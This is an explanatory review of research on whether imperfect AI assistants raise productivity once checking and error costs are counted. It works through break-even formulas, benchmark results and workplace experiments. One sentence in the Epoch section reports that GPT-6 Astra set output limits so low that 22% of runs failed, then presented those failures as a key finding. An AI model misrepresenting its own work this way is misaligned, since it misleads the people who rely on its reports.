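# Whether Imperfect AI Assistance Raises Productivity

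## What counts as a productivity gain

An AI assistant is a computer program that produces text, code, figures or suggested replies when a person asks for them in ordinary language. For several years, economists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out whether these programs help programmers, consultants, customer-service agents and other office staff get more done. Mostly they do, though some experiments found losses. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the productivity gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in experiments at real workplaces. These gains need explaining, because the assistants make frequent mistakes and the most capable ones can take many minutes to answer.

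### Output per hour, at a given quality

Productivity is output divided by hours worked. Comparing productivity with and without AI assistance is meaningful only if the output is equally good in both cases, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a market report without AI (the unaided time). With an assistant, the analyst finishes in two, so reports per hour appear to have doubled. But the report contains an escaped error, which is a fault still in the work at handover. It gives a competitor's revenue as $340 million when the true figure is $34 million. The client notices a week later, and the analyst spends three hours tracing the mistake, correcting everything that depended on it and explaining it to the client. The report has now taken five hours, so productivity has fallen by a fifth. If the client had never noticed, the analyst's timesheet would still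 show a doubling, and the loss would occur in the client's business, where nobody studying the analyst would look for it.

Researchers can account for quality in two ways. They can set a fixed standard and time how long people take to meet it, or they can record the time and have graders score the finished work, ideally without knowing who used the AI. If people finish sooner and quality holds or rises, the result is clearly a gain. If they finish sooner but the work is worse, someone has to weigh the faults against the time saved to decide whether it is a gain.

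The percentage saving in time differs from the percentage gain in productivity, though news reports often confuse the two. If the time per task falls by a share s, output per hour rises by s/(1 − s). A worker who needs 20% less time per task produces 25% more per hour, and one who needs 50% less time produces 100% more.

### What the assistants are

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next in a passage. Developers build the model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts a vast collection of text well. Further training on sample answers and ratings of answers makes it respond usefully to requests. To write an answer, the model draws one fragment at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

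The random draw is one reason the same request can produce a correct answer one time and a faulty one the next. Small changes in wording also shift the probabilities. It is therefore more useful to measure an assistant's error rate on a task than to ask whether it can do the task. The error rate, written q, is the share of drafts with a fault that would make the task's owner send them back. A draft is whatever the AI returns before a person has checked it.

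A hallucination is a fluent, specific statement that is false or has no basis in any source, such as an invented court case or sales figure. Training favours probable text, and a false sentence can be as probable as a true one, so readers usually can't recognise a hallucination by its wording.

Response time, or latency (L), is the wait between sending a request and receiving a usable answer. A short chat reply takes seconds. Models that first generate a large amount of intermediate reasoning take longer, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own before reporting back, take longer still. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, averaged 45 minutes per task on one set of benchmarks and took more than four minutes to produce its first output, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, based on measurements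 by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of computer use, down from roughly 75 for an earlier model. Customers who pay double can run Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### How good the drafts are

The broadest evidence on the quality of AI output comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026). They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, kept the tasks that involve text and on which a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, and turned them into 12,078 concrete examples. They gave each example to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the job scored every answer from 1 to 9, based on how a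 manager would judge it. A 7 meant that the answer was usable as delivered but only minimally sufficient, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. The error rate for the same answers is therefore 40%, about 50%, or 73%, depending on the minimum score the task's owner accepts. Any statement that an AI is "wrong 40% of the time" is incomplete without that standard. An answer that scored below 7 may still be useful, since scores of 4 to 6 meant the work was useful after editing.

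A more widely circulated figure from this research comes from an earlier version of the study. Fortune (2026) reported that models produced minimally sufficient work on roughly 65% of more than 11,000 tasks as of late 2025. The July 2026 version has more examples and separates the leading models from the rest. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But the predicted success rate never reached 80% in that period on tasks longer than about five minutes.

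Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation and repair, with office and administrative support at 63.9%. Tasks ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower.

These numbers probably overstate how well the models would do at everyday work. Each example came with all the information needed, so the models didn't have to find the right file or interpret a manager's vague request, and their answers were at most 700 words. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, came closer to a real job by testing six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help.

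Drafts by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every draft (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The 65% that Fortune reported from the MIT study was instead the share of drafts that were acceptable. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its write-up then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do, which a hurried reader could easily accept. However, Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models,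 including these newer two, met the employee standard.

Whole projects are harder still, but AI agents have improved at them very quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance commissions, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and on 15.8% within eight months. Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Agents have done worse on projects that require piecing together scattered material. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built on thousands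 of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files, in which Claude Fable 5, then the leader, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

The leading models return a usable draft for most short, self-contained writing tasks but still fail at most complete projects. For tasks in between, human intuition about difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety observes that agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what models can and cannot do the jagged frontier.

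### How researchers measure the effect on people

All these tests examine the AI working alone. The best way to measure what a person achieves with it is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without the AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who do not. They may be keener, more skilled or busier, and in a simple comparison of users with non-users, the effects of those differences would look like effects of the AI.

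Suppose 100 of 200 analysts, chosen at random, get an AI assistant. Those without it take 4.0 hours per report on average and those with it take 3.2, so the average effect is a saving of 0.8 hours, or 20%. Individual effects can differ from this average, and some analysts may have saved two hours while others lost one.

A different group of 200 analysts would have produced a slightly different result, and the confidence interval indicates how much results might vary. The 95% interval here is 0.3 to 1.3 hours. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect, but also with every other value in the interval, so the result does not prove that the tool is useless.

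Unlike time, quality has no natural unit, so one study may use a scale of 1 to 7 and another a scale of 0 to 100. To compare results across studies, researchers express differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If an assistant raises quality by half a standard deviation in such a distribution, a report that would have ranked in the middle without it would score higher than about 69% of unaided reports.

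People are still needed to do the grading. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of one model's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

Surveys cost far less than experiments but cannot replace them. Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* compares two. One, by the London School of Economics and the consultancy Protiviti, found an average saving of 7.5 hours a week per employee. In the other, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. The surveys covered different people, whose savings may really have differed somewhat, but results that far apart are of little use for measuring an effect of 10 or 20%.

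A worker who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it, and better survey questions would not change that. Workers can easily forget minutes spent waiting or rereading, and they cannot report errors they did not notice. Experienced software developers have even misjudged whether an assistant made them faster or slower.

### Often wrong, sometimes slow, and still useful?

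The error rate alone doesn't determine whether a tool with this many errors, and sometimes this long a wait, can raise output per hour at a given quality. A common objection is that checking the drafts takes up all the time that drafting saved, but this depends on how easy the errors are to spot. If a user can recognize and discard a bad draft in ten seconds, a tool that fails four times in ten may still be well worth using. A tool that fails only once in fifty may not be, if the user can't see the error and it ends up in a contract.

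Many of the best-known experiments used older models, from 2020 to 2024. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that performance on OpenAI's test of office tasks more than doubled between GPT-4o, from spring 2024, and GPT-5, from summer 2025. Several generations have followed. The experiments are also narrow. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of them dealt with simple, well-defined tasks and that most used OpenAI's GPT models.

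An older experiment remains a sound measurement of the tool it tested. It also provides lasting evidence about its participants' habits, such as how carefully they read a draft that looks finished, because these probably change more slowly than the software does. Its error rates and its list of tasks that the AI could not do are out of date. Because today's models are better, the old gains are a reasonable guess at the minimum for the same task done with the same care. But people give harder work to better tools, they may check the output less closely, and the strongest models now take longer to answer, so the size of the gain, and occasionally its direction, has to be measured again.

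## The time arithmetic of an assisted task

How many faulty drafts a worker can afford depends on how long the other steps of the task take. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds up the average time of an assisted task like this:

assisted time = P + L + V + q × s × R

P is the number of minutes spent writing the request and gathering what the AI needs, L is the wait for a draft, and V is the time spent checking it. The worker spends this time on every task, however good the draft is. The last term, q × s × R, is the average repair time per task, where q is the share of drafts that are faulty, s is the share of faulty drafts in which checking finds the fault, and R is the number of minutes it takes to fix each fault found.

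Assistance saves time when this sum is below H, the unaided time. Solving for q gives the highest error rate at which the worker still breaks even on the clock:

highest tolerable q = (H − P − L − V) / (s × R)

The numerator is the time the task would take without AI, minus the time the worker spends asking, waiting and checking. If nothing is left, even a flawless AI saves no time. If faults are quick enough to fix that the average repair takes less than the remaining time, the worker saves time even when every draft is faulty.

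### A worked example

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a market summary. With an AI assistant, the analyst spends 4 minutes writing the request, 1 minute waiting and 12 minutes checking the draft. The draft is faulty 40% of the time, which matches the share of answers in the MIT study that fell short of "minimally sufficient". The analyst catches 90% of faulty drafts and, in those cases, writes the summary from scratch, which takes another 60 minutes.

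Asking, waiting and checking take 17 minutes. Repair adds an average of 0.4 × 0.9 × 60 = 21.6 minutes, for a total of 38.6. The analyst spends 36% less time per summary and completes 55% more summaries per hour, even though the tool fails four times in ten and the analyst salvages nothing from the failures. The time savings disappear only when the error rate reaches 43/54, or about 80%.

If the analyst needs 30 minutes to check a draft instead of 12, the highest tolerable error rate falls from 80% to 46%. The 18 extra minutes add as much time to the average task as a rise of 33 percentage points in the error rate would.

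The time saved excludes time spent later on missed errors. The analyst misses one in ten faulty drafts, so 4% of the finished summaries contain an error. Over 100 summaries, the analyst saves 2,140 minutes but hands over four faulty ones. The saving disappears if each takes more than 2,140/4 = 535 minutes to deal with later, so the break-even error cost is almost nine hours.

This assumes that the analyst's unaided work contains no errors. If 3% of the summaries written by hand contain an error, including those rewritten after a bad draft, assistance adds only about two errors per hundred summaries, and the break-even loss per error nearly doubles to about 1,030 minutes. Lijo recommends reporting the break-even figure alongside any claim of time saved, so that readers can compare it with the loss an error causes in their own work.

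Changing one habit at a time shows how the terms trade off, with H at 60 minutes, q at 40% and faultless unaided work throughout:

| How the analyst works | Minutes per task | Share with an escaped error | Break-even error cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for 12 minutes, redoes faulty drafts | 38.6 | 4% | 535 |
| Checks for 30 minutes, redoes faulty drafts | 56.6 | 4% | 85 |
| Checks for 12 minutes, repairs faults in 20 | 24.2 | 4% | 895 |
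| Does not check | 5 | 40% | 138 |

An analyst who finds a fault can ask the AI for a new draft instead of writing one by hand. If each new draft has the same 40% chance of being wrong, and the analyst spends the same 17 minutes on each round, the average task takes 26.6 minutes and 6.25% of summaries contain an escaped error. The saving and the number of escaped errors grow by the same factor, so the break-even point stays at 535 minutes per escaped error. In practice, a second draft is probably less reliable than the first, because a task the AI has just failed is likely to be one of the harder ones.

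The analyst who doesn't check finishes in 5 minutes and looks twelve times as productive. Careful checking adds 33.6 minutes per summary and stops 36 faulty summaries in every hundred, so it saves time overall if each faulty summary would otherwise waste more than about 93 minutes. Skipping the check is common. In their global survey, described in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, though the question didn't measure how often.

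The damage from an escaped error varies greatly. In *The Workslop Crisis*, Scott cites an estimate by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford researchers that a colleague needs around two hours to rework a piece of AI output that looks finished but isn't. That is well below 535 minutes, but above the slow checker's limit of 85 minutes. Some errors do far more damage. Lockey and Gillespie recount that Deloitte Australia had to apologise for AI-generated errors in a report for which the Australian government was paying A$440,000.

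The most doubtful number in the example is the 90% catch rate. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. They caught 36.7% of the AI's errors working alone and 20.6% with help from an AI assistant. Those participants weren't checking work from their own jobs, so their catch rate may be a poor guide to the analyst's. But if the analyst caught only 20.6%, the average task would take 22 minutes instead of 38.6, nearly a third of the summaries would go out with a fault, and the break-even point would be 120 minutes lost per error. At BetterUp's figure of two hours per error, the errors would cancel the whole saving, even though the measured time saving would be larger.

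### How much checking pays

Even with perfect accuracy, the speedup cannot exceed H / (P + L + V), because the worker still has to ask, wait and check. In the example this ceiling is 60/17, or about 3.5 times. Lijo points out that this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

The ceiling rises if the worker checks less, so the next thing to settle is how long a sensible worker would check. Lijo treats checking as a search. If a fault is present, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is

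s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Workers therefore find faults fastest in the first minutes of checking. A worker finds 63% of faults in κ minutes and 86% in twice that time. The analyst, who finds 90% in 12 minutes, has a κ of about 5.

Write c for the later cost of an escaped error. Finding the fault now costs R, so each fault found saves c − R minutes. Suppose that after some checking there is still a chance r that the draft contains a fault. One more minute of looking finds it with a probability of about r/κ, so that minute is worth spending as long as r × (c − R)/κ is more than 1. The worker should stop once the remaining chance of a fault has fallen to

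κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, repair at 10 minutes and an escaped error at 600 minutes, this threshold is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, checking takes more time on average than it saves.

Lijo finds that, because the threshold doesn't contain q, a worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the optimal time lets through the same share of faulty work whether the AI is wrong 40% of the time or 4%. The worker checks for 19 minutes in the first case and 8 in the second, but 0.85% of the work goes out with a fault in both. A better AI therefore speeds up the work without reducing the share that is faulty, until the AI is so good that the worker stops checking. To reduce that share as well, the worker needs drafts that are easier to check, for instance because every figure comes with its source. Halving κ halves the share of work that goes out with a fault.

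The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search. When Lijo tried other shapes, the share of escaped errors changed as the AI improved. The result also assumes that the search is never quite complete, but a worker who looks up all nine figures in a draft can catch every wrong one.

A worker also has to know the error rate before deciding that checking isn't worthwhile. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 drafts for the same kind of task and find no faults. A high score on a public benchmark can't replace this check, because q is specific to the task.

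### Why over-trust looks fast

Over-trust means believing that the AI errs less often than it does. A worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is will stop checking too early. With the same time figures as before and a true error rate above 8.5%, this saves about 12 minutes per task but raises the share of work with an escaped error from 0.85% to 8.5%. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per task. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per task, although the timesheet shows a gain of 12 minutes.

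For a worker who still does some checking, the general formula for the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the worker overrates the AI. Overrating the AI wastes more time than underrating it by the same factor. Underrating it by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes per task, because unnecessary checking takes minutes, while a missed error can waste a day. Where errors waste a lot of time, a worker who is unsure how good the AI is should lean towards distrusting it.

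Lijo tested this on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the underlying numbers in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. One figure was wrong in 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through in 40 briefs. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 and let a wrong figure through in 22.5%. By that count, trusting the briefs too much saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

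Adding a warning to the instructions that claims about past accuracy were unverified didn't fix this. In 26 of another 40 reviews, conducted with the warning, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer also almost always looked up either all nine figures or none, contrary to the theory's separate prediction that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

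The experiment is good evidence about one model that was told the consequences of its choices, but people rarely know how serious an error will be, and they get tired. In a well-known experiment, consultants using AI on a task it handled badly worked faster and made more errors, but either over-trust or low stakes could explain that result equally well.

### When a small difference in checking ability matters

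The worker in Lijo's model counts all the harm from an uncaught error, whoever bears it. Employees often bear only part of it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a self-interested worker and an employer who cares more about correct results and less about the worker's effort. In the basic model, nobody misjudges the AI.

A worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI without checking the output, or give it to the AI and check the output. The best choice depends on how efficiently the worker does the task by hand and how reliably they catch the AI's errors. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks given to the AI, so the best share is always none or all. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch a worker's whole workload from one method to another.

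In the illustrative values that Huang and colleagues use, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks by hand and the AI on 65%. A quick worker whose checking would catch just under 35% of the AI's errors is better off working by hand, and the employer gets a value of 7.2 on the model's scale. An equally quick worker who would catch slightly more than 35% is better off handing everything to the AI and checking it, because that takes a little less effort. But the success rate then falls to 74%, and the employer's value to 7.0. The employer gains from the AI only once the worker catches about 38% of errors. If the worker catches 61%, the value rises to 8.8.

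The fall from 7.2 to 7.0 is small, but it is much larger when workers skip checking altogether. Suppose two workers are both poor at catching errors, and one is very slightly faster at doing the task by hand. The faster one keeps working by hand and is worth 7.1 to the employer, while the slower one gives everything to the AI and doesn't check the output, succeeds 65% of the time and is worth 4.9.

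Improving the AI can reduce the value an employer gets. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, which is still below the worker's own 75%. A worker who is quick but poor at checking, and who used to do the job by hand, now finds it easier to hand everything to the AI. The success rate on that worker's tasks drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer's value from 7.2 to 6.2. Employers can counter this by rewarding checking, if they can observe it.

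These numbers come from a theory with values chosen for illustration, so they aren't evidence of how common such workers are. Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. Readings with the AI took about a third less time. On these figures, the AI was worth using only if a wrong reading did less harm than losing about six times the clinician's usual reading time. But a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the exercise shows how to fit the model but doesn't test whether it is right.

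### What happened to "100x faster"

The same arithmetic explains a widely quoted claim. When OpenAI announced the GDPval benchmark in 2025, it said that leading models could do its tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", as Lijo quotes it. The tasks are realistic assignments from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts in each field compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which.

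The research paper behind the benchmark gives a much smaller number. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put the average unaided time on the 220 public tasks at 404 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert. But an expert who wants to use the draft has to review it first, and the graders took 109 minutes on average to do that. GPT-5's draft beat the professional's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, the average time is

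4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39. Patwardhan and colleagues did the same calculation for three older OpenAI models:

| Model | Drafts that beat the professional's | Speedup counting only the AI's time | Speedup with one try, then a redo | Speedup with repeated tries |
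|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o, the weakest model, answered fastest but would have slowed the expert down. If each review takes 109 minutes and the expert redoes the whole task after each failure, a model needs a win rate above about 28% to save time. GPT-4o's rate was well below that, and repeated tries lost more time because each one required another review. The savings in money also shrink once the expert's time is counted. The expert working alone cost 474 times as much as GPT-5 if only the AI's bill counts, but 1.18 to 1.63 times as much as using GPT-5 when the expert's time is included.

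The figure of 1.12 is probably too low because it counts every draft that failed to beat the professional's as useless. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that 29%, the error rate would be about 18% at most, and the speedup would be around 2.2. Lijo calculates limits without choosing a repair time. The speedup is 1.12 if fixing a draft takes as long as redoing it, and 3.56 if fixing it takes no time. The upper limit is the ceiling H / (P + L + V), so even a perfect model couldn't exceed it by much unless review became faster.

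Other simplifications make the estimate too generous. The calculation leaves out the time to write the request, and GDPval's requests are unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. The calculation also assumes that review catches every fault, and it leaves out the harm from the roughly 3% of failures that experts called catastrophic.

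*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 220 tasks with models newer than GPT-5. GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable model from Z.ai, matched or beat the work of an unaided expert on about 58% of them. It took longer than GPT-5, at 22.7 minutes per task. With these two numbers and the old review time, the GDPval formula gives a speedup of 1.34 with one try and 1.78 with repeated tries. The comparison with GPT-5 is loose, because the 58% includes ties and an AI judge did the grading. That judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

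Zeinali and colleagues also have records of experts who did these tasks with AI. The experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window, and the recorded time includes writing requests, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They took about 23% less time on average than experts without AI, a speedup of 1.3. Their work also seems to have been better, since GLM 5.2 matched or beat it only about half as often as it did the unaided work. The groups weren't randomised, and different people did the assisted and unaided versions. Still, the measured speedup is within the range that the 2025 paper calculated for an older model, and far below 100.

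### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues that the time and mental effort people spend checking AI's work often offset what they gain from using it. She calls this the verification burden in her essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, which the Kansas Press Association republished in November 2026. Workers who hand part of a job to a machine are still responsible for the result, and they have to do a new kind of work to regain control over it.

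Feigh gives three reasons why checking is hard. People usually know when they have finished writing something, but they can't easily tell when they have checked enough, because they don't know whether there is an error or what it would look like. Finding an error also starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. Finally, checking is discouraging because it often turns up nothing, so people who work with a reliable system gradually become less watchful.

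Each reason affects a different part of the formula. Lijo's stopping rule requires the worker to know the AI's error rate and how long faults take to find, and a worker who knows neither will check too much or too little. Repeated rounds of correction raise R. Fading attention lowers s, which can cancel out an improvement in the AI. If the error rate falls from 40% to 10% while the worker's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, the share of work with an uncaught error stays at 4%.

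In the worked example, the draft arrives after 5 minutes, so the AI appears to save 55 minutes, but checking and repair use up 33.6 of them, or 61%. In the GDPval calculation for GPT-5, review and redoing use up 89% of the apparent saving. These numbers support Feigh's claim that the burden of checking and repair is large and that the speed of a first draft is a poor measure of productivity. They don't support the stronger claim in Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity*, which uses Feigh's essay as its evidence that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth". Some of the saving remains in both calculations, and Feigh herself says that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax".

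The burden cancels the whole gain on some short tasks. If an email takes two minutes to write, a minute for the request, half a minute of waiting and half a minute of reading leave no time saved. The same happens when the only way to check the answer is to do the work again, so that V is close to H. This may be true of a legal argument that depends on reading every cited case, or a calculation with no independent total to compare it with. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI, so the burden may outweigh the gain for them too. The gain can also be lost after the task is finished, if an undetected error causes a loss greater than the break-even amount.

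## Editing drafts and choosing among suggestions

A worker can change or reject much of what an AI produces and still save time. Correcting a draft often takes less time than writing one from scratch, which lowers the repair time in the formula above. And when suggestions appear automatically, rejecting one takes only as long as reading it.

### Editing a draft

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang measured how much time people save when they can start from an AI's draft. In early 2023, they gave two writing tasks each to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. The tasks were press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Between the two tasks, a randomly chosen half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced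 people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and writers earned more money for higher grades.

On the second task, people who weren't offered ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those who were offered it took 11 minutes (about 40%) less, and their grades were 18% higher. At that rate, a person finishes about two thirds more texts per hour. The effect of using ChatGPT is probably larger than these differences, because a fifth of the people who were offered it didn't use it, and 10 to 20% of the comparison group did.

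Nearly all the time saved was drafting time. In an earlier version of the paper, with 444 participants, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked people how they divided their time. Before they had ChatGPT, they spent about a quarter of it brainstorming, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Based on average times, drafting fell from roughly 13 minutes to about 4, while editing rose from about 7 to 8 or 9.

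The editing did little to improve the result, however. A third of the participants with access said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and 53% said they edited it. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of their changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. The earlier version of the paper put the unedited share at 68%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both versions reported little editing. People who worked on the pasted text for longer didn't get better grades, and ChatGPT's users as a group didn't get better grades than the raw ChatGPT answers that Noy and Zhang slipped in among the texts to be graded.

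Participants given ChatGPT gained mainly because its draft was already better than what most of them would have written and took little time to make presentable. The tasks helped, because none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so there was little to check. An extra 11 minutes of fact-checking on a press release would have cancelled the time saving. Two months later, 42% of the people who had been given ChatGPT in the experiment were using it at work, compared with 27% of the others. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

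### Suggestions that workers can ignore

Some assistants offer suggestions unprompted as a person works, which eliminates the time spent asking and most of the waiting. Suppose a worker needs t seconds to read and judge a suggestion, uses a share a of them, and saves g seconds with each one used. The suggestions save time overall when a × g is greater than t. If t is 7 seconds, a worker who uses 38% of the suggestions has to save more than about 18 seconds with each one used, and a worker who uses 20% has to save more than 35.

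*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a tool of this kind among 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The tool used one of OpenAI's GPT models, further trained on the company's chats. It showed the agent possible replies and links to technical documents, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. When it had too little training data for a situation, it showed nothing, so agents did not have to read its weakest suggestions.

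The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in output after getting access with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers decided who got the tool first, so this was not a randomised experiment, and the agents who received it were already somewhat more productive. Comparing agents with their own earlier records removes lasting differences in productivity between them. A small pilot in which the company chose agents at random gave similar results, though the data include only 22 of the pilot agents who received the tool.

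Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter than the previous average of 43 minutes, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Agents became more productive even though they followed only 38% of the AI's suggestions on average, either by copying the text or by typing something very similar. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month became about 10% more productive, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gains, but agents who had more to gain may also have chosen to follow more. No group followed suggestions less often over time, and the agents who had followed the fewest at first increased their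 use the most.

The tool shortened chats by 15% for the kinds of problems an agent had met least often, compared with 10% for those the agent had met most often. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, but a link to the right document can save the agent a long search when a customer asks about deducting child support from an employee's wages. The time a suggestion saves depends both on how good it is and on how long the worker would have needed without it.

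Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a larger and properly randomised test. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on 5,940 agents who handled refunds, exchanges and delivery complaints by chat and had all been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them could see a suggested diagnosis of the customer's problem and a suggested solution. The results depend on what one measures:

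- Speed improved slightly. Agents identified the problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, or about 5 seconds out of nearly 8 minutes.
- Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%.
- Repeat contacts didn't change. Before and during the experiment, about 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. The estimated effect is zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 percentage points either way.

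Customers were a little happier but no more likely to have their problem solved. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine which solutions an agent may offer, and the tool didn't change those rules. A company would overestimate the tool's benefit if it looked only at ratings and see no benefit if it looked only at repeat contacts.

The small time saving is less surprising given how the agents worked before. A chatbot had already dealt with the simpler requests, and agents could search a library of ready-made replies. They spent an average of about 9 seconds typing each message, so a suggestion that only saved typing would save barely more time than the 6 to 8 seconds they took to decide on it. To save more, it had to spare them from working out the problem. The results fit this explanation, since typing time didn't change and the largest saving was in identifying the problem.

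Agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, usually without changing a word. About 18% of the agents never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. The agents who used some suggestions and ignored others were not very selective. They used a suggestion 22.8% of the time when it matched the type of problem they recorded at the end of the chat, and 19.1% of the time when it didn't. The measure is crude, because Ni and colleagues matched suggestions to problem types by keywords, and a suggestion can be useful without naming the problem. Still, being free to ignore suggestions protects quality only if people ignore the right ones, and these agents did so only slightly more often than chance.

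### What people can do once the AI is gone

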